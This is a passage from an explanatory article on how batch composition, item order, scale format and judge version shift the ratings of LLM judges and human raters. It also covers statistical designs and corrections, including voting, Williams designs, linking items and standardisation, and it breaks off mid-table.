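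flip rate = *e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> − 2*e*<sub>AB</sub>.

If a judge evaluates the same items twice and gets 30% wrong each time, with 23% wrong both times, it changes 14% of its decisions while its accuracy stays the same.

Measures of ranking quality can miss the effect of document order. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared five models trained to score documents. Their ranking quality was almost identical, but when the documents came in a new order, the overlap between the sets of documents a model kept before and after the change ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets.

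Batching also changed how often some judges flagged comments as harmful. Gemma flagged 49% of the comments when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, and Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. An evaluator who graded one model's outputs in batches and another's one at a time could mistake this shift for a difference in safety.

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were more stable, but new batches still changed 6% to 15% of their harm and grading decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than the largest baseline. On harm, batching improved these models' AUROC by 0.011 to 0.057. The models had given many comments the same score when scoring them one at a time, and they distinguished more finely between comments in a batch. Smaller batches only partly solved the problem for the five main models. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions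 still differed from single-item grading.

### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things for an item: its neighbours (the membership of the batch), the order in which they appear, and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar separated these by changing some and keeping the others. Here are the results for Qwen3 8B on harm:

| What changes | What stays the same | Decisions changed |
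|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | Slot, membership | 9.3% |
| Order of the neighbours, slot | Membership | 12.8% |
| Order of the neighbours, membership | Slot | 13.0% |
| All three | Nothing | 14.9% |

Changing the membership as well as the order and slot raises the flip rate from 12.8% to 14.9%, so membership by itself accounts for 2.1 points. Slot by itself accounts for 1.9 points (14.9 − 13.0), and order for about 9.3. The remaining 1.6 points are an interaction: the effect of certain neighbours depends on the item's slot. These differences add up because half the flip rate equals the variance that the changed factors cause in the yes-or-no decision. The first row is the least certain because it covers only five of the 25 slots.

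Flip rates also depend on how many items lie close to the cut-off. Xie and Alanwar therefore fitted a model in which the judge answers yes when a hidden score exceeds a threshold, and divided the variance of that score by source. Across the five judges and two harder tasks, order accounted for 42% to 69% of the variance that new batches introduced, and slot for 9% to 32%. Membership accounted for 15% on average, and for between 11% and 22% in a larger follow-up.

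In this model, the share of decisions that context changes grows with the square root of the variance it contributes. For a cut-off in the middle of the scores, context that contributes 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of decisions, and context that contributes 10% changes 14.4%. A batch can therefore change many decisions while barely affecting the average quality of the scores.

*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a model trained to pick out relevant documents. In batches of 10, about 55% of the variance in its verdicts came from randomness that occurred even with an identical prompt. Order and slot together contributed 36%, and the choice of neighbours 9%. Without the randomness, which Xie and Alanwar's method largely avoids, the choice of neighbours accounts for about a fifth of the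 variance. Huang and colleagues treat these figures as a rough guide because the sources of variance are not fully independent.

### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

When a judge writes 25 scores in a row, the context for each score includes the texts of the other items and the scores already written. To separate the effects of these two, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it scored a target item, edited part of its context, and measured the probability of each possible score. They used 200 targets per task, in the middle and last positions.

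Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions on harm and grading. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, so the two effects are not additive. This may be partly because replacing only one leaves the model with verdicts that do not fit the texts, and the model was often less certain when they did not fit.

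The values of the earlier scores also matter. Lowering them all by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, while replacing them with the scores the same neighbours had received alone changed only 2% to 12%. The first slot provides evidence without any edited scores. A model writing its first score sees all the texts but no earlier scores, and reordering the neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in that slot, compared with 10% to 12% in the other slots tested.

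### Why star ratings hardly changed

On the star task, putting the reviews in new batches changed the written rating for 16% to 21% of them but the decision for only 3% to 4%. About four in five of the rating changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, such as from 5 to 4. The task was also easy for the judges, who were rarely unsure about a review. Their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks when they graded items alone.

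On the harder tasks, a judge's certainty was a less reliable sign that its decision would stay the same. Changing the batch flipped 14% to 38% of the decisions a judge was unsure about when it saw the item alone, and 6% to 21% of those it was sure about. An evaluator who regrades only the items with uncertain scores would therefore miss many unstable decisions.

### What voting leaves

An obvious remedy is to grade each batch in several random orders and take the majority verdict on each item. Xie and Alanwar did this for two different divisions of the items into batches, and counted how many verdicts still differed between them:

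| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

A majority vote over different orders of the same items cannot remove the effect of which items are rated together. But most of the remaining flips occur because a majority vote ignores how close each score was to the cut-off and so reduces noise slowly. Even if the choice of items had no effect, voting over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips.

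Taking a majority vote over different batches also varies an item's neighbours, but it converges on the verdict the item usually gets when graded with others, which can differ from the verdict it gets alone. A single random batch disagreed with single-item grading on 16.0% of decisions, and the majority of 15 random batches still disagreed on 12.6%. Moving the cut-off so that both methods gave the same number of positive decisions reduced the disagreement only to 10.4%.

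These results show that the choice of batch affects verdicts, but not that grading an item alone always gives a better one. In four of the ten combinations of judge and task, the majority verdict across the 15 batches matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did on the items where the two differed.

### Contrast with earlier items

None of this shows in which direction neighbouring items shift a rating. Chen and colleagues tested that in a 2024 study of threshold priming in LLMs. Two GPT models and two Llama 2 models rated the relevance of passages to a search query from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with the same target passages. Human assessors had rated these 2 and the passages before them either 0 or 3.

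With four earlier passages and four targets, all four models generally scored the targets lower when the earlier passages were highly relevant. Scholer's assessors showed the same contrast effect. In longer batches, the pattern held for the two GPT models and the smaller Llama model. The larger Llama model showed no significant difference with four earlier passages and eight targets. With eight of each, its effect reversed, but the reversal was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

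In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), Chen, Fang and colleagues gave older models prompts that described a personality. With a highly agreeable personality, the priming effect was smaller in all eight batch designs for two Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not check whether the judgments remained accurate, which matters because a prompt that made a model give every passage a 2 would also eliminate priming.

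In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Every batch contained all 30 in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

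Some of that gap arises because each proposal appears only once per batch, so an acceptance leaves slightly fewer good proposals for the next slot. If Gemini had always given each proposal the same verdict, this alone would have caused a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The observed gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so there must be another cause. Variation in leniency between batches may hide part of the effect, because acceptances tend to follow acceptances in a lenient batch.

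To take these influences into account, Li and Ding modelled the log-odds of acceptance as

*θ* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*Y*<sub>2</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub>*Y*<sub>3</sub> + *γ* + *u*,

where *θ* is the quality of the proposal and *Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>2</sub> and *Y*<sub>3</sub> are the last three verdicts, scored 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The term *γ* applies only to the first proposal in a batch, and *u* is the leniency of the batch as a whole. A negative *β* means that an earlier acceptance lowers the chance of another one.

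All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one than after rejecting it. For Gemini, only that previous verdict had an effect. The verdict three places back also affected GPT-5.4-mini, and all of the last three verdicts affected Claude. Claude also treated the first proposal differently. In 100 new batches, the fitted models' 95% prediction intervals covered 34 of 36 observed transition rates, such as how often a judge accepted a proposal after rejecting one.

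The judges' leniency varied considerably between batches. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance in a typical batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. All batches contained the same proposals, so this variation must come from their order or from randomness in the model's output.

Li and Ding did not separate the previous verdict from the quality of the previous proposal, so their results could reflect either threshold priming or streak avoidance. Xie and Alanwar's edits suggest that both earlier texts and earlier verdicts can matter, but Xie and Alanwar used other models and did not report whether lower earlier scores raised or lowered the next one.

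Keeping the chat history creates a similar dependence. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new chat or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The history changed the most frequent answer in 15.3% of cases overall, 29% for code and 6% for meals. The code question was whether the code was "production-ready". Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. In two of the models, a history of factual questions, such as the capital of France, had much less effect than a history of evaluations. The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit describes a pull towards the earlier answers, but his formula and results imply a shift away from "no" after mostly negative ones.

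### Is this range-frequency theory?

Range-frequency theory predicts the direction of each change in a verdict from the worst item, the best item and the rank of the rated item, so changed verdicts alone do not confirm it. Item order is not in the theory's formula, so reshuffling a batch should change nothing. Most of the flips that Xie and Alanwar found came from order and slot, which the theory does not cover.

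Part of the effect of batch membership might be a range-frequency effect, but random batches are a weak test of this because they resemble one another. An item of median quality has on average 12 of its 24 neighbours below it, typically give or take about 2.4. If range and frequency have equal weight, a shift of 2.4 ranks would move the item's rating by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Xie and Alanwar also describe an earlier experiment that surrounded borderline comments with either benign or harmful neighbours. That is much closer to a proper test, but they report only that verdicts changed, not in which direction.

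Threshold priming is in the direction both principles predict. They predict a higher rating for a target passage of relevance 2 when the others in its batch are 0s, which puts it at the top, than when they are 3s, which puts it at the bottom. But the range and the target's rank changed together. The targets also always came last, so a judge that compares each passage with the previous few would show the same pattern.

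The nearest evidence for a frequency effect comes from Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*. Two models decided which studies belonged in five literature reviews, either one study at a time or in batches of 20. The table shows how batching changed the share of studies they included, in percentage points:

| Studies that belonged in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
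|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

If a judge tends to use "include" and "exclude" equally often, batching should raise a low share of inclusions and reduce a high one. Llama's results seem to fit this pattern at first glance. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may move towards an intermediate share of inclusions in each batch.

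However, the frequency principle would not by itself explain a large drop in a review where half of the studies belonged, unless Llama had included far more than half of them when it saw each one alone. The reviews also differed in topic and criteria, and only one was balanced. GPT-5 mini hardly changed in the three reviews with the fewest relevant studies, where the push towards equal use of the categories should have been strong.

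Telling the models the true share of relevant studies did not solve the problem. When Llama judged studies in batches, this information changed none of its 6,642 decisions. The students in Levari and colleagues' study likewise widened their idea of blue after being warned that blue dots would become rarer, but the cause may be different.

Marks and Vollberg (2026) provide evidence on the range principle in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. Two models rated the amounts under three conditions: one amount per prompt, one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, and all 40 amounts in one prompt. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power *ρ*. A £10 win is rated ten times as good as a £1 win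 if *ρ* is 1, but only 1.6 times as good if *ρ* is 0.2.

The value of *ρ* was about 0.2 when the models saw one amount at a time, 0.34 to 0.56 when they could also see earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all the amounts together. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model spreads its ratings across the range when it can see other amounts. This fits the range principle, which predicts a straight line if latent value is proportional to money.

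It is less clear whether frequency affected the ratings. Half of the amounts were £2 or less, so the frequency principle predicts that ratings rise steeply up to about £2 and more slowly after that. With equal weights for range and frequency, a £2 win should get about 33% of the rating of a £12 win. The range principle alone predicts 17%, and the fitted curves imply 17% to 21%. Taken at face value, these percentages would imply a range weight, *w*, of roughly 0.86 to 0.98, compared with about 0.5 in people.

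But the data also fit a model that simply multiplies each amount by a constant, with no psychological scaling. Such a model is easy to apply to money because the stimulus is already a number. Marks and Vollberg did not vary the range or skew of the amounts, so we don't know whether a £5 win would have been rated lower alongside a £50 win.

### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies varied range and rank separately while randomising the order. A decisive experiment would put the same target items into batches that differ only in their neighbours. Suppose the targets include an answer of latent quality 50, in batches of 11 answers. The best answer always has a quality of 100. The worst has a quality of 0 in half of the batches and 40 in the others, which changes the range. Independently of this, most neighbours are either worse than the target, so that it ranks eighth from the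 bottom, or better, so that it ranks fourth. These are the ratings that the theory predicts for the target on a five-point scale:

| Worst answer | Most neighbours | *w* = 1 (range only) | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0 (frequency only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worse | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 0 | Better | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 40 | Worse | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 40 | Better | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Raising the worst answer from 0 to 40 should lower the rating by 1.33*w* points, and changing the neighbours from mostly worse to mostly better should lower it by 1.6(1 − *w*) points. Each effect gives a separate estimate of *w*, and if the two estimates differ, the theory in its simple form is wrong.

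An LLM judge may also base its ratings partly on the rubric instead of the batch. If the batch determines only a share *c* of the rating, both effects shrink in proportion, to 1.33*cw* and 1.6*c*(1 − *w*). For example, effects of 0.20 and 0.24 points would mean that *c* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.5. But with two effects and two unknowns, some values of *c* and *w* would fit almost any pair of effects in the predicted direction. The experiment therefore needs several targets of different quality, so that the theory can be tested against the whole shape of the curve, as in the salary experiments.

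Each batch should appear in many random orders, with the target item in each position equally often, so that contrast with the previous item averages out. Repeating some prompts unchanged would show how much ratings vary even when the prompt is the same. Estimates of the items' underlying quality must come from another source, such as human pairwise comparisons, because a judge's own ratings could contain the distortion being tested.

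Half of the prompts should show the other answers but ask for a score only for the target. If the skew of the other answers affects the target's score only when the judge also scores them, the judge is probably balancing its own scores. If the skew has an effect in both cases, the judge is rating the target by its position among the other answers, which is closer to what Parducci proposed for people.

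## Which conclusions survive context effects

Context effects do more damage to some uses of ratings than to others. Someone who wants the best of ten answers needs less from the ratings than someone who wants to know whether a model has become safer since last year. In the two-stage model, each use makes a different demand on *J<sub>k</sub>*, the rule that turns latent quality into a rating in context *k*:

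| Use of the ratings | What it requires of *J<sub>k</sub>* |
|---|---|
| Ranking outputs | All outputs share the same rule, and it rises wherever their qualities differ |
| Comparing system averages | The systems share the same rule, and it is a straight line over the range of their outputs |
| Applying a pass mark | The rule always reaches the pass mark at the same latent quality |
| Comparing scores across studies or dates | The rule is the same in both |

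### Ranking outputs

If output X is better than output Y and the same increasing rule applies to both, X gets the higher rating. The rule can stretch one part of the scale, squeeze another or lower every score by a point without changing the order. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), which concerns the evaluation of search engines, states the general principle that an ordinal scale permits any increasing transformation because it records only order. If each system has an odd number of outputs, its median rating is the rating of its median output, so a shared increasing rule can create ties between systems' medians but cannot reverse their order.

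The argument fails if the rule is flat where the outputs differ, for example at the top of the scale, or if context affects some outputs more than others. Cooper and Yamagishi cite research in which the scores of speech samples heard in isolation did not necessarily correlate with the scores of the same samples heard in a paragraph or dialogue. A single increasing rule cannot link two sets of scores that do not correlate. A ranking also needs enough raters, whatever the context. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a reanalysis of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge in which the order of the systems depended on the number of listeners and the choice of sentences, and the significant differences only stabilised at 30 listeners.

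### How the better system can get the lower average

Suppose system A produces two outputs of latent quality 50, and system B produces one of 20 and one of 70, so A has the higher mean, 50 against 45. Raters judge these four outputs together with twelve from other systems whose quality ranges between 50 and 70.

B's outputs are the worst and the best of the 16, so an output of quality 50 has a range value of (50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.6. But it outranks almost nothing. A's outputs share ranks 2 and 3, which gives a frequency value of (2.5 − 1) / 15 = 0.1. With *w* = 0.5, the judgment is 0.35 and the rating is 1 + 4 × 0.35 = 2.4. B's outputs get a 1 and a 5:

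| System | Latent qualities | Mean quality | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50 | 50 | 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 20, 70 | 45 | 1.0, 5.0 | 3.0 |

The individual outputs are in the right order, but the frequency principle reverses the order of the averages. A's average is 1.4 + 2*w*, so A would win if *w* were above 0.8. If the twelve other outputs lay between 20 and 50 instead, the frequency value of A's outputs would be 0.9 and their rating would be 4.0, while B's average would still be 3.0. Whether A loses by 0.6 points or wins by 1.0 therefore depends on the other systems in the test.

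The order of two averages is sure to survive a context effect only if the effect changes every score *s* to *αs* + *β*, with *α* above zero. *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022) explains that an interval scale permits exactly these transformations. The range principle alone produces one, which is why A has the higher average when *w* is 1.

Some comparisons of averages hold under any increasing rule. If A has at least as large a share of outputs as B above every level of quality, B's average can't be higher than A's when the same increasing rule is applied to both. In the example, A has the larger share above 40 but B has the larger share above 60, so which average is higher depends on the rule.

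Economists have argued over the same problem in happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, treat answers such as "very happy" as intervals of a continuous distribution. In large samples, the estimated distributions of two groups almost always cross, as those of A and B do, so some increasing transformation reverses the order of their means. A reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, gives a simple test of whether relabelling the reported scores could reverse a regression result. It describes the reversals that Bond and Lang propose as speculative in cases where relabelling could not reverse the result.

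A similar check works for AI ratings. If system A's share of ratings at or above each score from 2 to 5 is at least as large as system B's, no relabelling that keeps the five scores in order can give B a higher mean. If A's share is larger at some scores and B's is larger at others, some relabelling could reverse the ranking. That possibility is less speculative for AI ratings than for happiness, because experiments have shown that the mix of items predictably changes how raters assign scores.

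### Random order and averaging

Many evaluators give an LLM judge a batch of items in random order, repeat this with new orders, and average the verdicts on each item. Li and Ding worked out the effect of this procedure when the judge accepts or rejects each item and each verdict influences the next.

The method can find the best item because, over many random orders, all items meet nearly the same mix of contexts, so better items have higher acceptance rates. The mixes still differ slightly because an item never follows itself. Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, the method picks the best item if that item's acceptance rate in an average context exceeds the runner-up's by a certain margin, which shrinks as the number of items grows. For 30 proposals and the effect they estimated for Gemini 2.5 Flash, their formula gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points.

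Comparing groups of items is riskier, because the chance of acceptance is an S-shaped function of quality. Take two invented groups with the same mean quality on the log-odds scale:

| Group | Qualities (log-odds) | Mean quality | Chances of acceptance | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 38%, 38% | 38% |
| B | −2.5, 1.5 | −0.5 | 8%, 82% | 45% |

B looks better only because its items are more varied. Rating more batches gives more precise estimates of the 38% and the 45%, which makes the difference more statistically significant but doesn't remove the bias caused by the more varied items.

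Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items that had equal means but very different spreads. A fair method should favour each group about half the time. Averaging favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and in 98% with 150. The share of simulations with a false significant difference rose from 18% to 55%.

Evaluators can instead fit the regression model introduced earlier, choosing the parameter values that make the observed sequences of verdicts most likely. This separates each item's quality from the effects of the previous verdict, first position and batch leniency. They then average the estimated qualities within each group and subtract one average from the other.

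In the same simulations, a standard significance test based on this model gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time. When one group really was better and the spreads were equal, both methods identified the better group in at least 99.8% of simulations.

Whether averaging is biased depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Li and Ding define the quality of a group as its mean on the log-odds scale. An evaluator who wants to know what share of a system's answers the judge would accept should compare acceptance rates, and in the invented example B does have more answers that the judge would accept. The S-shaped curve would cause this discrepancy even if earlier verdicts had no influence.

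The method of analysis affected the conclusions in a real comparison of two statistical techniques for linking related terms in research papers. Three LLM judges rated 30 links, 15 from each technique, in 160 batches. An earlier human evaluation had favoured one technique. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings favoured the same technique under both methods of analysis. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings also favoured it under the regression, but their averages were inconclusive. Gemini's averages significantly favoured the other technique, while its regression was inconclusive. The human evaluation is not independent, because it comes from a paper by Li and others that proposed the technique it favoured.

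### The Williams design

Random orders can be uneven by chance, so that one item often comes first or repeatedly follows a strong rival. A Williams design, named after a 1949 paper by E. J. Williams, prevents this. For four items, it consists of four batches:

| Batch | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

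Each item appears once in every position and directly follows every other item once. The evaluator assigns the items to the letters at random, and does so again for each further set of four batches. A square with these properties exists for any even number of items.

The benefit is small. In simulations with six items, Li and Ding used the tendencies they had estimated for Claude, which would accept an average item 91% of the time in first position and 42% in second. The design raised the chance of finding the best item by 1.2 percentage points with 6 batches and 3.1 points with 18. With Gemini's tendencies, under which position hardly mattered, the design made no detectable difference. Balanced orders reduce random error but don't change the S-shaped curve, so they did not improve group comparisons, where averaging still favoured the more varied group 98.5% of the time with 150 batches.

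Li and Ding derived all these results for yes-or-no verdicts. Scores from 1 to 10 would need a different model, and the bias and the best design would have to be worked out again.

### Pass marks

A pass mark requires only one point of the rule to stay fixed, but context can move that point. In the earlier example, a pass mark of 4 corresponds to a latent quality of 60 in the wide test and 80 in the narrow test, so an output of quality 70 passes only the wide test.

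A moving cut-off can also change which system has the higher pass rate. With a cut-off at a latent quality of 40, both of system A's outputs pass and only one of system B's does. If the cut-off moves to 60, neither of A's passes, but one of B's still does.

A judge's correlation with human scores does not show how far its scores are above or below them on average. When Sunkavalli's judges scored the Brazilian essays out of 1,000 points, Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon's Nova Lite had similar correlations with the human scores (0.50 and 0.47), but Llama averaged 30 points above the human scores and Nova Lite 148 points below. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on the human score but would fail on Nova Lite's.

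Context effects that cancel out on average can still change many decisions based on a cut-off. A decision flips only if the item's rating is close enough to the cut-off for context to push it across. The share of items that close is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the shifts, so flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance that context contributes.

Xie and Alanwar make this exact for normally distributed scores. If context contributes a share *D* of the variance and the cut-off is at the median, the share of decisions that differ between two contexts is

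arccos(1 − *D*) / π ≈ √(2*D*) / π.

With *D* = 1%, this gives the 4.5% reported earlier. Cutting context variance to a ninth still leaves about a third of the flips. By contrast, the loss in a judge's ability to separate good items from bad ones is proportional to *D* itself, which is why batching barely affected AUROC.

When the cut-off is far from the median, fewer decisions flip because fewer items are near it, but the flips can make up a larger share of the flagged items. Suppose a harm filter flags the top 7% of outputs and context contributes 1% of the variance. The full formula predicts that about 1.5% of all decisions differ between two contexts. Half of those are outputs flagged in the first context but not in the second, or 11% of all outputs flagged in the first.

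### Scores from different formats

In November 2026, *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* measured how changing the rating format affects levels and rankings. Jev and two similar models, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, rated 1,500 texts for each of three tasks. The original scales had four verbally described levels for humour and five for the other tasks, and the researchers replaced them with scales of three or seven. The table shows how the average score for the same texts changed, in percentage points of the full scale:

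| Task and new format | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, three levels | −2.8 | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| Humour, seven levels | −7.6 | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| Helpfulness, three levels | +2.2 | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness, seven levels | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Relevance, three levels | +5.9 | +7.9 | +1.1 |
| Relevance, seven levels | +2.6 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

Jev's scores in the new formats had rank correlations of 0.963 to 0.996 with its original scores. Clef's relevance scores had lower correlations, of 0.903 to 0.938. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations mean that 3% to 8% of pairs of texts changed order for Jev and 11% to 14% for Clef.

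Jev's average humour score for identical texts would drop by 7.6 points from a four-level study to a seven-level one. Both the number of levels and their descriptions changed, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

### Scores from different groups of people

When different people rate different items, even the order may be wrong. In an experiment by Birnbaum, people who saw only the number 9 rated it as larger than a separate group rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, found that this was mostly an artefact of the scale, which ran from 1 to 10. More than half of the people who saw a 9 rated it 9. On a slider without numbers, people rated 221 as larger (3.79) than 9 (2.61).

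But Leong and colleagues also found a reversal on the slider. People rated −2 as larger (2.37) than other people rated 2 (1.58), presumably because each number brings its own context to mind, and −2 is large compared with other negative numbers.

An LLM judge may not apply a constant standard even when it grades one item per prompt, if it compares a child's story with other children's stories and a legal brief with other legal briefs. Leong and colleagues tested only people, so this is only a possibility.

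### Scores from different versions of a judge

Comparisons over time often also involve a change of judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score for the same essays changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, although the two models' correlations with human scores were almost equal (0.53 and 0.51). If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its scores would fall sharply even if its students' writing had not changed.

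A newer judge isn't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning proposals:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (standard deviations) | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Share of the top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
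| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Gemma's shift could be due to chance. Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's change as mainly a shift of the whole scale, but more than a third of its top proposals were also replaced. Ties and randomness in the judges' output may explain some of that turnover. Converting old scores to new ones with a single increasing function corrected the averages but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals shifted. Such a function cannot restore the order of two proposals that have changed places.

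Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so it could no longer express the difference in its scores. The new judge replaced 59% of the previous selection, not much less than the 70% or so that choosing 30% of the proposals at random would have replaced.

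## Designs and corrections that reduce the bias

No correction can recover differences that the ratings never recorded. If a judge gives 93% of proposals the same score, rescaling just moves them all together. Evaluators therefore need to control the context before anyone rates, and to use statistics only for the shifts that remain. Each remedy targets a particular bias:

| Remedy | Bias it targets | Main cost | What it leaves |
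|---|---|---|---|
| Same or balanced set for every rater | Differences between raters' contexts | Planning | Distortions that all raters share |
| Practice items from the full range | Committing to a scale too early | A few minutes per rater | Effects of rank |
| Fixed items repeated across studies | Shifts between studies | Extra ratings in every study | Ceilings, and shifts specific to new items |
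| Standardising each rater's scores | Lenient or strict raters | Can erase real differences | Distortions that all raters share |
| One item per prompt | Influence of other items | More input tokens | Effects of the rubric and numbers |
| Calibration on human-scored items | An LLM judge's severity | 30 to 100 human-scored items | Disagreement about individual items |
| Comparison instead of scoring | Uneven use of a numeric scale | More judgments | No absolute level |

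Contrastive decoding, random-number correction and averaging over both directions of a scale address biases in how a judge uses numbers, so they do not reduce the effect of neighbouring items on its ratings.

### Balanced sets

When all raters score the same items, a difference between their averages comes from the raters or the order of the items. Large studies have too many items for that, so the designer can instead give each rater the same share of outputs from every system.

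Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe how hard it became to give each annotator an equal mix of systems at WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. In 2018, annotators scored single sentences in sets of 100, and the organisers aimed for equal proportions from every system in a standard set. In 2019, WMT began showing annotators the sentences of a document in order, because some errors are visible only in context. The organisers drew documents at random until a set had 70 sentences. All sentences in a document came from the same system, so a set of five 14-sentence documents would cover at most five systems.

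In 2022, WMT added calibration sets, which several annotators scored from 0 to 100. The annotators used the scale very differently, even on the same translations. Without these shared items, a harsh annotator would have been indistinguishable from one who had received bad translations.

Quality checks can also change the context. WMT inserts damaged translations to catch careless annotators. Knowles and Lo found that annotators tended to score an unchanged sentence slightly lower if they had seen damaged sentences earlier in the same document. Giving every rater the same number of these checks at least spreads this effect evenly.

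In a balanced design, the same rule *J<sub>k</sub>* applies to every system, which is enough to rank outputs but does not fix what a 4 means. The best range of quality to include depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to distinguish close competitors to keep the range small and accept low scores for the worst of them. An evaluator who wants to apply a fixed standard should include outputs from every level of that standard, even if some are much worse than anything a current system produces.

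### Practice items and finer scales

Practice items from the whole range let raters settle on a scale before their ratings count. This helps most when raters see one item at a time. Tests that will be compared should use the same practice set.

Practice does not remove the effect of rank, which also appeared in the salary experiments, where people saw the full list in advance.

A finer scale is easy to add, but its benefits are limited. In *Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, Cicchetti and colleagues simulated raters who used between 2 and 100 categories. Reliability rose steadily up to seven categories and hardly improved after that, so a seven-point scale is a reasonable default for human raters. This result concerns only agreement between raters. The evidence on whether finer scales reduce context effects is mixed, so raters using a 100-point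 slider still need a balanced set of outputs.

### Fixed items that link studies

To compare scores from two studies, an evaluator can include some of the same outputs in both. Here are invented average ratings for three such linking items:

| Linking item | Old study | New study |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Middling | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Strong | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A straight line converts new scores to the old scale:

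old = 2.0 + 0.75 × (new − 1.2).

Suppose an older system scored 3.7 in the old study and a newer one scored 3.6 in the new study. The newer system is probably slightly better despite its lower raw score, because its 3.6 converts to 3.8 on the old study's scale.

The middling item is essential because, in Zieliński's tests, the mix of recordings mainly shifted scores in the middle of the range. A conversion based only on the best and worst recordings would have missed most of the effect. Several items at each level are better than one, because a single item can have peculiarities. Raters should not know which items are for linking, because knowing could change their expectations.

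Linking assumes that a new output's rating shifts as much as that of a linking item of the same quality. This could fail for synthetic voices if listeners now dislike a buzzing sound that they tolerated ten years ago, because old recordings with the buzz would lose more points than new ones without it. Linking also cannot separate outputs that all received the top score.

### How standardising can erase a real difference

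Researchers often try to remove differences between raters by converting each rating *x* to a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. WMT has used this method, and so did *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). *ELQA* (2022) explains the reason for it, which is that some raters are more generous than others even when they agree on the ranking.

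But a z-score only shows how an output compares with the others that the same rater scored. Suppose two raters apply exactly the same standard, and each sees outputs from only one system:

| Rater | System | Ratings | Mean | z-scores |
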